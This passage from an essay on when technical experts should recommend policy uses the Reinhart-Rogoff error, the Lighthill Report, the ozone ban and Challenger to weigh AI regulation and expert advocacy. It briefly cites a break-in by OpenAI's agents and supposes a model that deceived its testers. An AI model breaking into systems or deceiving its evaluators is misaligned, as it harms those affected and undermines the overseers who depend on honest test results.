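Herndon and colleagues found three problems. A spreadsheet formula left out five of the 20 countries. The calculation also omitted some years of available data, including several in which Australia, Canada and New Zealand had high debt and growing economies. And Reinhart and Rogoff gave each country the same weight, regardless of how many years its debt had been above 90% of GDP.

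The spreadsheet slip alone lowered the average by only about 0.3 percentage points, although it made the headlines and the World Economic Forum's guide attributes the −0.1% figure to it. The other two problems mattered more, and New Zealand shows their combined effect. Its other high-debt years were missing, which left only 1951, when its economy shrank by more than 7%. That year counted as much as Britain's 19 high-debt years, in which growth averaged 2.4%. Without New Zealand, the original seven-country average would have been about 1.2%.

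Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the spreadsheet error at once. They denied choosing the data selectively, saying they had not yet checked the missing years when they did the work. They also offered a reasonable defence of weighting countries equally. If every year counts equally instead, one country with decades of high debt can dominate the result. There is no neutral way to choose between the two methods, but a careful reader could still have asked to see both results. Pollin (2014) was still answering criticisms of the replication the following January.

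#### From an average to a rule

Even if the original numbers had all been correct, they would have shown only that high debt and slow growth go together. A finance minister couldn't have concluded from them that cutting debt would help. Slow growth can also produce high debt, because the ratio of debt to GDP rises whenever GDP falls, even if a government borrows nothing. Japan's growth collapsed in the early 1990s, years before its debt passed 90% of GDP. US debt was above 90% from 1946 to 1949, when output was falling because wartime production had ended. Both cases lowered average growth among high-debt countries, though neither shows that debt slows growth.

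A minister who accepts that debt slows growth still needs a reason to think that something changes when debt reaches 90% of GDP. The corrected figures show growth about one percentage point lower above 90% than in the band just below it, which is far from a sudden collapse. "Growth in a Time of Debt" averaged growth within four broad bands of debt, and those averages couldn't show where a sudden drop occurs because the paper itself set the boundaries. Lawmakers face the same difficulty with a compute threshold, because they also have to turn a smooth trend into a single number.

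The minister also needs an effectiveness premise, that cuts will lower the debt-to-GDP ratio. Suppose a country with a GDP of 100 and a debt of 90 cuts spending by 1. If the cut lowers GDP by 0.5, the ratio falls to 89.4%. If it lowers GDP by 1.5, which is possible in a deep slump, the ratio rises to 90.4%, even without counting lost tax revenue. The paper had no information about which would happen.

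Reinhart and Rogoff objected that they had never claimed that debt alone explained the slow growth, and that critics had wrongly treated their finding as a call for austerity. They pointed to their later work on longer periods, in which growth was still about one percentage point lower when debt was high. They were largely right about what the paper contained, and politicians supplied most of the steps from its finding to austerity. In *Debt and Growth in a Time of Controversy*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Furth still warned that a country that borrows heavily for routine spending may be unable to borrow in a war or a recession. The correction does not affect that argument, which never depended on the 90% line.

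It is also unclear how much the paper changed policy. Osborne had been promising cuts before it came out, and Pollin describes it as a "bulwark" of austerity, meaning a support for something that already exists. The incorrect figure probably made the cuts easier to defend.

### A pessimist about AI

Sceptics also move from forecasts to policy, and one example comes from AI. In the early 1970s, Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more requests to fund AI research, so its chairman asked Sir James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids, for an independent opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and talking to researchers, and presented his conclusions as a lay person's view.

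The *Lighthill Report* (1973) divided AI research into three parts. Two of them, the automation of particular jobs and the use of computer models to study the brain, had produced some respectable results, though fewer than people had hoped. The third, which Lighthill called "building robots", covered general work on machines that see, handle objects, use language and solve problems. It was supposed to connect the other two, and he found its progress discouraging.

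Lighthill's main technical reason was the *combinatorial explosion*. When a program searches for a solution by trying combinations, the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of the problem that a better computer hardly helps. He argued that programs succeeded only when people had built in a lot of knowledge about a narrow subject. The best chess programs of the time played like a good English club player, and their strength came mostly from rules that people had written for judging positions. He wrote that money spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted" and that reading handwriting seemed out of reach. He called the general-purpose program that many researchers dreamed of "as remote as ever" and thought it unrealistic to expect one in the twentieth century.

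The report contains no costed recommendations, and Lighthill left the decisions to the council. But he predicted to the council, which provided the funding, that the middle part of the field would lose prestige and then funding. According to an overview published with the online text, the report caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and at the council, which lasted almost a decade. British researchers did not mount another major effort until a meeting in September 1982, whose findings fed into the Alvey Programme, a large national computing project. Lighthill had supported automation and brain modelling, but people came away doubting AI as a whole.

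The report's forecast was fairly good. Nobody built a general-purpose program before 2000. Respected scientists who had written to Lighthill were much less accurate, suggesting that one might come in the 1980s and that machines might surpass human intelligence by 2000. Lighthill did worse on some details, since by the late 1990s machines were reading handwritten cheques for banks.

The weak point was the step from forecast to funding. Lighthill set aside anything that might happen after the end of the century as too uncertain to influence present research decisions, which in practice gave every benefit after 2000 a weight of zero. That rule suits a company choosing a product, but it suits basic research badly because the benefits often take longer than 28 years to arrive and the yearly cost is small. General-purpose AI models, which can write programs, translate and hold a conversation, appeared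 about fifty years after the report.

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, attacked a different premise in a reply that the council published alongside the report. Sutherland saw the middle category as basic research that aimed to find the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He could not see how the two parts that Lighthill approved of would flourish without it. If he was right, a council could not cut the middle category without harming the other two. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, complained in a review of the report that Lighthill named many researchers but referred to none of their papers specifically. McCarthy had his own interest in AI funding, but anyone can check his complaint, which is serious for a document meant to guide grants.

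Lighthill has a good defence. He said plainly how little time he had spent, asked the council to compare different informed opinions, and debated McCarthy and others on television in June 1973. His critics' replies appeared in the same volume as his report. The cuts may also have done little lasting damage. The methods that eventually worked needed far more computing power than anyone had in the 1970s, and a decade of extra British funding might only have produced more block-stacking robots. But Britain also lost researchers and experience during that decade, and the council could not use the forecast alone to weigh that loss against the money saved.

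### Comparing the failures

| Case | What held up | What failed | Who turned it into policy advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich | Population kept growing at about the expected rate | The impact premise, that food would run short, and the value premise, that a false alarm would cost nothing | Ehrlich himself |
| Swine flu | A pandemic was possible | The decision rule, which had no date for thinking again | Health officials |
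| Reinhart and Rogoff | Growth was somewhat slower when debt was high | The calculation, then the impact premise that debt was the cause; the effectiveness of cuts was untested | Mostly politicians |
| Lighthill | No general-purpose program appeared before 2000 | The decision rule, which ignored later benefits, and possibly the premise that the council could cut one part safely | The funding body and its academic advisers |

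Only the austerity case involved a plain calculation error, and correcting it would not have settled whether austerity was the right policy. The other cases resemble Hinton's advice on radiologists, where a reasonable technical judgment led to a bad recommendation because of something outside the expert's field. Ehrlich knew about populations but misjudged farming. The flu specialists understood the virus well enough, but they had not planned for how politically difficult it usually is to cancel a program that a president has announced.

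Better forecasting would have helped more in some of the four cases than in others. An accurate forecast of India's harvests would have refuted Ehrlich's argument for triage. A more accurate forecast in March 1976 was impossible, so the government's best option was to leave the final decision open. A more accurate forecast would not have helped Lighthill's readers, because the one they had was already right for the period it covered.

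These four cases don't show how often experts give bad advice. They are famous because they went wrong, and they could be four failures out of five recommendations or out of five thousand. Successful warnings are also easier to forget, since a prevented disaster leaves no victims to write about. The agreement to protect the ozone layer is one of the few successes that people still remember.

The selection also understates failure, because it misses mistakes that nobody uncovered. The mistakes described here came to light because Califano ordered an inquiry and Herndon kept asking for a spreadsheet, and few recommendations get that much scrutiny. An expert who wrongly says there is nothing to worry about, or who sees a danger and keeps quiet, may never appear on a list of failures. A fair estimate of how often experts fail would have to start with a complete set of recommendations, chosen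 before anyone knew how they turned out.

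## When was it right to act on an uncertain technical forecast?

Governments were right to begin protecting the ozone layer years before scientists agreed how much of it was in danger. Seven people died on the space shuttle Challenger after managers overruled engineers who couldn't prove their warning was correct. In both cases, the experts' recommendation to act was sound even though the forecast behind it was not settled.

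### Spray cans and the ozone layer

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for spray cans and refrigerators because these gases hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing in the lower atmosphere removed them, and the amount in the air roughly matched everything industry had ever made. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, two chemists at the University of California, calculated that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would knock chlorine atoms off them. Chlorine destroys ozone, the gas that shields people from ultraviolet light. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule by taking one of its oxygen atoms. When the resulting compound meets a free oxygen atom, the chlorine comes loose and can attack more ozone.

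They were far less sure how much ozone would be lost. In their paper, they gave no percentage, relied on a simplified model of how air mixes, and warned that scientists knew essentially nothing about chlorine reactions on particles in the stratosphere. They called for better estimates and recommended no policy.

Rowland did recommend a ban at congressional hearings in September 1975, testifying that, scientifically, "the case for an ultimate ban is quite clear". According to Capital Chemist, industry representatives, NASA's administrator and the heads of the government's own task force urged Congress to wait for a National Academy of Sciences study due early the next year. Rowland overstated what science could show, because chemistry can't establish that ozone is worth more than the products people would have to give up. It was also reasonable to ask Congress to wait a few months for a study,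 though a request to wait until the estimates settled would have been harder to justify.

In 1976 the academy's research council estimated that 7.5% of ozone would eventually be lost. Three years later it raised the estimate to 16.5%, with half of the loss coming within 30 years (Jacobs, 1980, *New assessments of ozone depletion*). A British government report from the same period described the significance of such estimates as doubtful. A later paper by the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimated a loss of 3% to 10% from the two main CFCs, or 4% to 13% with related chemicals included.

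American agencies acted before the estimates converged. They announced restrictions in 1976 and 1977, although the academy's report had favoured going slowly, according to Resources' *Aerosol Sprays*. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs as propellants in spray cans, except for essential uses. Sweden also banned most aerosol uses, while most other European countries and Japan were more cautious about restricting them.

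None of the estimates predicted the 40% loss of ozone over Antarctica during the southern spring that British scientists reported in 1985. The loss was so much larger than the models had predicted that the scientists first suspected their instruments. Chlorine does its worst damage there through reactions on particles in polar clouds, a kind of reaction that Molina and Rowland had listed as unknown.

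Two years later, in Montreal, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed a treaty limiting CFCs. It originally required industrial countries to halve their use by the end of the century. It also provided for scientific assessments and for changing the limits in response. Governments tightened the limits in London in 1990 and in Copenhagen in 1992, turning the cut into a phase-out. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, described the treaty to the Senate as science serving public policy (Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*).

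By November 2026 countries had phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) projects that, if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic and by 2040 over most of the world. Weather made the 2026 Antarctic hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, but NOAA (2026) quotes an estimate that it would have been one to two million square miles larger if the chemicals had stayed at their peak level.

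The negotiators also made a bad forecast. They exempted CFCs and similar substances that factories use up in making other chemicals, because they expected little to leak and production to decline. Instead this use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and the leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years, according to a study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The treaty's members meet every year and can still change the rules to fix this.

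### What supported the ban before the numbers settled

Hardly anyone disputed that ozone loss would be harmful, since more ultraviolet light means more skin cancer. The Los Angeles Times (1986) cited a 1982 academy estimate that each 1% of ozone lost would cause another 12,000 to 30,000 cases. A 3% loss would then mean at least 36,000 extra cases, and a 16.5% loss up to 495,000. Someone could accept the lowest estimate and still think that using a particular propellant in deodorant wasn't worth the extra cases.

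The uncertainty was also confined to the size of the ozone loss. Chemists could measure the reactions in a laboratory and the gases in the air, and they knew that the gases came from industry. Their estimates of the loss varied, but most of the plausible ones led to the same decision on spray cans.

That decision cost little because substitutes existed. Consumers could buy pump sprays, roll-ons, or cans with a different propellant, and some were already boycotting CFC sprays. *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) lists these boycotts as a contribution alongside science, public policy and technical innovation. The 1978 ban did not cover refrigerators, whose coolant would have cost much more to replace at that time. A chemist's calculation about the stratosphere could not have shown that replacing the coolant was worth the cost.

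A government that banned CFC sprays by mistake could have lifted the ban, but one that waited for certainty would have had a larger problem and no quick way to undo it. Molina and Rowland estimated that the gases last 40 to 150 years. If they decay at a steady rate, between 78% and 94% of what was in the air would still be there ten years after all production stopped. American production of this family of chemicals had been growing by 8.7% a year, fast enough to double in a little over eight years.

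### The night before the Challenger launch

The shuttle's two booster rockets were built in segments, and rubber O-rings sealed the joints against hot gas. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had found soot behind the rings after several flights. The worst case came from the coldest launch so far, in January 1985, when the rings were at 53°F (12°C). On 27 January 1986 the forecast for the next morning's launch was about 26°F. The engineers, including Roger Boisjoly, feared that the cold rubber would be too stiff to seal in time.

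Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 53°F. The report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident describes what followed. NASA managers asked Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, to quantify the danger, and he said he couldn't. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past an O-ring on a launch at 75°F. George Hardy of NASA said he was appalled by the recommendation, but that he wouldn't launch against it. Thiokol's managers then left the call to confer, and one of them told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. About half an hour later the company recommended launching. A joint in the right-hand booster failed the next day, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off.

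Unlike Geoffrey Hinton's advice on radiologists, the engineers' advice needed hardly any knowledge outside their field. They had to judge one launch of a rocket they had helped to build, and everyone on the call wanted the crew to come home. The alternative was to wait until noon or the afternoon, as Thiokol had suggested in an earlier call that day, and NASA could have waited longer if it was still too cold then.

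Boisjoly couldn't put a number on the risk, but this mattered less than the managers thought. Suppose, using invented figures, that a day's delay cost $1 million and that losing the shuttle and its crew would be as bad as losing $3 billion. Waiting a day would then be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than 1 in 3,000. An engineer who can't say whether the extra risk from not waiting is 1 in 10 or 1 in 500 can still say with some confidence that it is above 1 in 3,000.

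Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, had a better objection. He said that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights, and that under such a rule NASA might not launch until April. The proposed minimum of 53°F was only the lowest ring temperature at any past launch, and nobody had shown that the rings failed just below it. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, could see why NASA questioned 53°F, but not why it would accept anything below 40°F, since the motor was supposedly qualified for 40°F to 90°F. Mulloy's argument was good against 53°F as a permanent rule, which was weakly supported, but it had little force against the well-supported advice not to launch at 26°F.

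### Who had to prove what

Contractors normally had to show NASA before a launch that their equipment was ready, but that night the engineers had to show that it was not. Lund told the commission, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready," and said he had not noticed the change until days later.

The engineers could not have met that demand. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that a proof that the seals would fail would have been false, because five of them held even on Challenger. The engineers claimed only that the cold raised the risk by an unknown amount. No test they could run before morning would have proved that the seals would fail, but their claim was enough to show that nobody had proof that the launch was safe.

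Richard Rudner argued that how much evidence to demand depends on which mistake would be worse. By asking for proof of danger, the managers treated a needless delay as worse than a lost crew, though none of them would have agreed with that if anyone had asked.

The same demand can be implicit in how experts talk. Rockwell, which built the shuttle orbiter, worried that ice on the launch pad would damage it. The head of its space division told his staff to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought it unsafe to fly. At the meeting, his colleague said that Rockwell "cannot assure that it is safe to fly", and NASA's director of shuttle engineering didn't take that as advice against launching. The ice did not cause the accident. But Rockwell expressed only its uncertainty, when it could have said both that it didn't know how likely damage was and that it advised waiting.

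Silence also did harm. After Thiokol changed its position, a NASA manager asked whether anyone on the line disagreed, and nobody spoke. Boisjoly had argued until he saw that no one was listening, so it would be unfair to put much blame on him. But Mulloy could then report to his superiors that the matter had been resolved, and the officials who could have stopped the launch never heard about the argument. The launch director testified that he would not have launched if he had known, and the commission thought it highly unlikely that the other officials would have.

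NASA could not have stopped for every worry, since engineers always have doubts about some of a shuttle's thousands of parts. But a failure of the joint could destroy the vehicle, and NASA had already formally restricted launches because of it. Mulloy had waived that restriction six times in a row. Each safe landing probably made the next waiver easier, though it showed only that the joint didn't fail every time. The engineers' advice would have been good even if Challenger had landed safely, because one more safe landing would not have shown that the joint was safe.

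### How far AI resembles either case

The ozone case resembles AI in how hard mistakes are to reverse. A company can't recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it, just as nobody could collect CFCs from the stratosphere. Production is also concentrated in both cases, with a few companies making nearly all advanced AI chips and a modest number of chemical firms having made CFCs.

The biggest difference is that another gas could replace CFCs in deodorant sprays, whereas the AI skills that are dangerous are often the useful ones. A model that can troubleshoot virology experiments can help both a vaccine developer and someone making a virus. Some AI policies do come close to the 1978 ban on CFC spray cans. For example, if a company refuses to give the public detailed help with dangerous viruses but lets vetted laboratories keep access, most users lose almost nothing. Halting all large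 training runs is more like banning CFCs in 1974 from every refrigerator and hospital cold store. Someone who expects extinction could still support a halt, but would need a much better estimate of the danger than the spray can ban required.

The benefits of AI are also in dispute. Some people claim that it could double human life expectancy, and nobody claimed that for aerosol propellants. In Charles Jones's model, the risk worth taking rises sharply if AI also lengthens lives, so people who agree about the danger can still disagree about what to do. The evidence of danger is also weaker than it was for aerosol propellants. Researchers can run trials of how much AI helps laboratory novices, and incidents like the break-in by OpenAI's agents are informative, but the claim that people would lose control of a superintelligence has no support comparable to the measured chlorine reactions.

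Countries could also restrict CFCs without fearing that their rivals would gain an advantage. The United States and Sweden did so almost a decade before the treaty and lost very little, while a country that restrains its AI companies may fall behind in weapons and industry. Cheating on the ozone treaty also leaves traces in the air. At their November 2026 meeting, its members discussed why the amount of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, in the atmosphere doesn't match what countries report. Inspectors looking for a secret training run would have no such sample to take. Elizabeth DeSombre called the ozone treaty "particularly remarkable, and remarkably particular", which is a fair warning against expecting the same success elsewhere (DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*).

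Challenger is a closer match for the decision whether to release a particular AI model next week. The company's own testers may find that the model can do things no earlier model could, so that past safe releases are little guide, and they may advise a delay while they run more tests. Like Thiokol's engineers, they know the system, they are judging a single decision, and they can propose an alternative with few drawbacks. A delay may have more drawbacks if a rival is about to release a similar model, whereas NASA had no competitor about to launch. The comparison also doesn't extend to a pause of the whole industry. Boisjoly never had to argue that the country should stop flying shuttles, which would have required judgments about science, defence and national prestige, where he had no special knowledge.

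The burden of proof is less settled for AI than it was at NASA, where everybody knew the normal rule and the managers drifted away from it in one evening. People still disagree about whether developers or those who want restrictions should bear it. A tester who advises delay may therefore face the same demand that Lund gave in to, from managers who sincerely believe it has always been the rule.

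## Should technical experts recommend policies at all?

Paul Ehrlich wanted the United States to stop food aid to countries he considered beyond saving, and advice like his persuades some people that scientists should report their findings and leave recommendations to politicians. Thiokol's engineers advised NASA not to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the accident persuades others that an expert who sees a danger must press for action. People in between think that whether experts should recommend policies depends on what they recommend and how openly they do it.

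### Four roles for a scientist

Roger Pielke Jr., who studies how governments use science, set out the best-known scheme of the roles experts can play in policy in the 2007 book *The Honest Broker*. *Making sense of science in policy and politics* summarises the four roles. Suppose a legislature is considering a compute threshold. A *pure scientist* publishes research on scaling and takes no part in the debate. A *science arbiter* answers the legislature's factual questions, such as how many models will exceed 10^25 FLOP next year. An *issue advocate* argues for one option. An *honest broker* sets out the options, perhaps including new ones, and explains what each would probably lead to. Pielke compares the honest broker to a travel website, which lists possible destinations without recommending one.

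Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy, but he objects to *stealth issue advocacy*, in which experts present a political choice as if it followed from the science alone. "Scaling laws show that we need a limit of 10^25 FLOP" would be an example, because scaling laws are smooth curves that don't single out any particular limit. Opponents of the limit then have to attack the science, even if they actually disagree about how much safety is worth.

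The right role for an expert also depends on the situation. Pielke contrasts an approaching tornado with the dispute over abortion policy. Everyone in the tornado's path wants to survive, so advice to go to the cellar is hardly more controversial than the forecast, but no forecast could settle the dispute over abortion. Much of the argument over whether AI researchers should campaign comes from disagreement about which case AI resembles. A researcher who is sure that superintelligence would kill everyone thinks AI is like the tornado, while a colleague who expects a small risk and large benefits thinks voters may reasonably differ about what to do.

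In *Can Science Policy Advice Be Disinterested?* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2008), a review of Pielke's book, Bruce Smith called the honest broker "a unicorn" because everyone in Washington has interests and values. He also thought Pielke worried too much about stealth advocacy, since politicians already assume that every adviser wants something. Pielke largely accepts the first criticism as it applies to individuals and says that committees make the best honest brokers. But Smith noted that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change is the kind of broad committee Pielke recommends, and that Pielke accuses it of stealth advocacy too.

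*From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (Dotson, 2022) offers an alternative from the political scientist Charles Lindblom, the *thoughtful partisan*, who admits to taking a side but looks for measures that opponents could accept. Dotson's example is an institute in Massachusetts, where companies pay fees for using toxic chemicals. Its scientists help the companies find cheaper and safer substitutes instead of trying to prove how dangerous each chemical is, and some former opponents of regulation have come to support it. An AI researcher who wants slower development could similarly work on ways to verify a treaty, which people who oppose a slowdown today might still want. Dotson concedes that this approach tends to produce gradual change, which won't satisfy anyone who thinks there are only a few years left.

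### Questions that science can't answer

A science arbiter can't settle every question that looks scientific, because science can't answer some of them. Alvin Weinberg, a physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, called such questions *trans-scientific*. *Science and Trans-Science* (Weinberg, 1972) gives an example about radiation. A dose of 30 roentgens doubles the mutation rate in mice. If the effect is proportional to the dose, the yearly dose that regulators then accepted would raise the rate by about 0.5%. Researchers would need about 8 billion mice to detect such a small rise with 95% confidence.

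Weinberg's other main example was a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimated its chance by combining the failure rates of the parts, and might arrive at 1 in 10 million per reactor per year. Checking this directly would mean running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, with about one accident expected in that time. Nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor might fail. Weinberg also counted as trans-scientific the behaviour of particular people, such as what the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev would do in the Cuban missile crisis, and questions about what is valuable.

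The probability that AI will cause human extinction is harder to estimate than that of the reactor accident, because the reactor engineers could at least test the parts. The question of whether the Chinese government would keep to a treaty for 11 years resembles the one about Khrushchev. But a letter in *Minerva*, also headed *Science and Trans-Science*, accepted Weinberg's idea while separating questions that science can never answer from those it can't answer yet. How much AI helps novices in a laboratory was a matter of opinion until Active Site ran its trial, so researchers should hesitate to call a question unanswerable when nobody has tried the experiment.

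Weinberg thought that a scientist's first duty in these debates was to make clear where science ends, which is hard for people with a reputation to protect. Beyond that point, he thought, the public has as much right to be heard as the experts. He also thought the public could improve the result, and gave open debate part of the credit for American reactors having more safety systems than Soviet ones, some of which had been built without containment shells. But he admitted that people who repeatedly hear about an unlikely accident may come to think it likely.

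### Judging outside one's own field

The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne is stricter about what experts may conclude. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. *Epistemic trespassers* are experts in one field who pass judgment in another where they lack the evidence, the skill, or both. The chemist Linus Pauling, for example, won two Nobel Prizes but insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer and cure colds, even after medical studies found otherwise.

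Trespassing is easy to miss when a question needs evidence or skills from several fields, which Ballantyne calls a *hybridized question*. "Should governments pause AI development?" is one. An expert who notices that a question is hybridized should become less confident in any answer, unless one of three defences holds:

- The other field has no relevant evidence or skills, as is true of astrology.
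- The expert's own evidence settles the question conclusively.
- The expert's skills work equally well in the other field.

Ballantyne thinks trespassers can rarely rely on any of them. If the evidence were conclusive, people would probably have stopped arguing. Skills do transfer between similar tasks. In one experiment, boys who had learned how water bends light adjusted faster than others when the researchers moved an underwater target to a new depth. But skills transfer much less well between dissimilar tasks, and people who lack knowledge of a field often can't tell that they lack it.

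According to Ballantyne, experts can still comment on questions in another field if they learn that field, work with people who know it, or make conditional claims, such as "if virologists are right that this skill is the main obstacle, then this model removes it". The table applies this idea to the premises of an AI policy.

| Premise | Who usually knows most | What AI researchers can add |
|---|---|---|
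| What models will be able to do | AI researchers and forecasters | Test results, including unpublished ones |
| Whether developers can control a much stronger model | AI researchers, although nobody has studied one | Experiments on current models |
| What harm or benefit would follow | Virologists, security specialists, economists | Which tasks models do reliably |
| Whether the remedy would work | Lawyers, regulators, diplomats | Whether a rule is measurable and how a developer could evade it |
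| Whether the result is worth the cost | Voters and their representatives | Their own opinion as citizens |

AI researchers can therefore contribute to most rows of the table, but few could complete it alone. A researcher can explain that distillation would let a developer avoid a compute threshold, but a lawyer would know better whether a regulator could demand records from the company that trained the teacher model. The same standard applies to critics of AI policy. An economist who is confident that models will stop improving is as far outside their expertise as a computer scientist who is confident that job retraining works.

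Other writers think Ballantyne is too strict or too vague. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, argue that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than philosophers have recognised, but must also know whose views to take very seriously. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, asked who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. That is a good question about superintelligence, where no established field has a record of being right, but a much weaker excuse for trespassing on treaties and job losses, which people have studied for decades.

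### A duty to warn

Experts may do wrong by staying silent within their field as well as by speaking outside it. *Some thoughts about epistemic hiding* (2022), a blog post by a teacher of philosophy, raises this question without assuming that experts have a duty to speak. The case for such a duty is strongest when the harm is grave and few other people know about it. An AI company employee who sees alarming test results fits that description, since outsiders can't warn anybody about results they have never seen.

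A duty to disclose a danger is easier to defend than a duty to recommend a remedy. An employee can report that a model deceived its testers without knowing whether a licensing law would help. But listeners sometimes don't grasp a danger from the facts alone, as when Rockwell warned NASA about the ice on Challenger's launch pad. When the decision is narrow and the listener has to act soon, an expert should probably say what they would do as well as what they know. The argument for a duty to recommend a general pause is weaker, because that decision involves far more than the expert's own test results.

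Some advocates go further and say that neutrality favours the status quo. When a committee sets out options without choosing one, the default stays in place, and in AI the default is that companies continue at the pace they prefer. These advocates are right about the effects of silence, but that doesn't show which side an expert should take, because silence would equally help to preserve a ban that had gone on too long. The expert's remedy may also be worse than doing nothing, as Ehrlich's triage probably would have been.

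### Justifying a restriction to people who disagree

Even a sound expert recommendation may not give a government good enough grounds to force people to follow it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor appeal to the liberal democratic principle that the state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They think this principle matters most when a policy imposes large, uneven burdens. For example, a ban on releasing models that anyone can download would mainly burden the people and companies that benefit from them.

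Taken literally, the principle forbids too much. Reasonable people reject the beliefs behind many tax rates, planning rules and drug laws, but democracies enforce them because an elected legislature passed them and a later one can repeal them. The principle is also hard to apply to inaction. A government that allows a dangerous experiment is relying on the belief that the risk is small, which reasonable people can also reject. If both restricting and permitting must satisfy the principle, possibly neither will, and somebody must choose the default. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, which is a defensible value judgment, but not everybody shares it.

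A weaker version of the argument holds up better. A government must give reasons that people can examine, and "an expert told us 10%" isn't such a reason. Even officials interpret these numbers in incompatible ways. Lina Khan, then chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called a 15% chance of doom optimistic, while Narayanan and Kapoor would use that word only for a figure about a thousand times lower.

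People who disagree about a probability can still accept the same policy for their own reasons. In the 2022 tournament, the middle half of the AI experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. Suppose a long halt would cut the risk in half. Someone who puts the risk at 12% should back the halt if extinction is more than 17 times as bad as the halt, and someone who puts it at 0.25% should back it only if extinction is more than 800 times as bad. Anyone who thinks extinction is between 17 and 800 times as bad needs to know the probability before deciding, and the experts disagree too much to provide it. But even if a reporting rule removed only a thousandth of the risk, someone who puts the risk at 0.25% should back the rule if extinction is more than 400,000 times as bad as the paperwork, and very few people would deny that it is.

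The principle is therefore a strong objection to a halt based on one group's estimate, but a weak one to a rule that costs little. The 1978 ban on spray cans easily overcame the weaker objection, because even the lowest estimates of ozone loss justified it.

### Experts and the public

A government might worry less about deferring to AI experts if the experts wanted what the public wants. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compares the two groups using 2024 surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom Pew found among authors and speakers at AI conferences.

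| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years | 39% | 64% |
| More worried that government will regulate AI too little than too much | 56% | 58% |

The experts may be more hopeful because they know more, because hopeful people choose to work on AI, or because they earn their living from it. We can't tell which from the survey. Excitement is partly a matter of values, on which experts have no special authority. The number of jobs is a question for labour economists, and most of Pew's experts were not economists. The experts and the public gave almost the same answer on regulation, so an expert who asks for more of it doesn't obviously disagree with the public.

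AI researchers also disagree. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, yet between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction. They were also divided on whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity, so an advocate who claims to speak for "the experts" on the pace of AI is claiming a consensus that doesn't exist.

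### Does advocacy cost scientists their credibility?

Most people don't seem to mind scientists giving policy advice in principle. Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, surveyed 71,922 people and found moderately high trust in scientists, at 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Only 23% disagreed that scientists should actively advocate specific policies, and many others had no view. The survey defined scientists as people who study subjects such as medicine, physics and history, so the answers may not apply to engineers at an AI company.

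People's reactions to a specific piece of advocacy are better evidence than their opinions about advocacy in general. In 2014 John Kotcher and colleagues showed more than 1,200 American adults a short biography of an invented climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post under his name. The posts ranged from a report of new findings to a call for a specific policy. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, by a member of the team, Wilson was no less credible when he called for limits on emissions from coal power plants. He lost credibility only when he called for more nuclear power plants. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* describes that loss as slight.

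Only about 200 people read each of the post's six versions, so the study could easily have missed a small loss of trust. It also tested only one post and nothing partisan. When the study came out, the climate scientist Simon Donner warned that it was no "green light" for scientists to say anything they like (*Public may be more accepting of advocacy*, 2017).

Taking sides in an election had a much larger effect. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president in 2020. For *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, Zhang (2023) recruited 4,260 Americans in the summer of 2021 and showed half of them a summary of the endorsement. The others read about the journal's new visual design. Among Trump supporters, the endorsement lowered trust in *Nature* as a well-informed source by 0.85 standard deviations, a very large effect for one short message.

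Participants could then request articles about vaccines and new COVID variants. About 37% of the Trump supporters who hadn't seen the endorsement asked for one from *Nature*, compared with about 23% of those who had. Their trust in American scientists in general also fell, but by much less (0.13 to 0.16 standard deviations). The endorsement had little effect on Biden supporters, and there was little sign that it changed anyone's opinion of the candidates.

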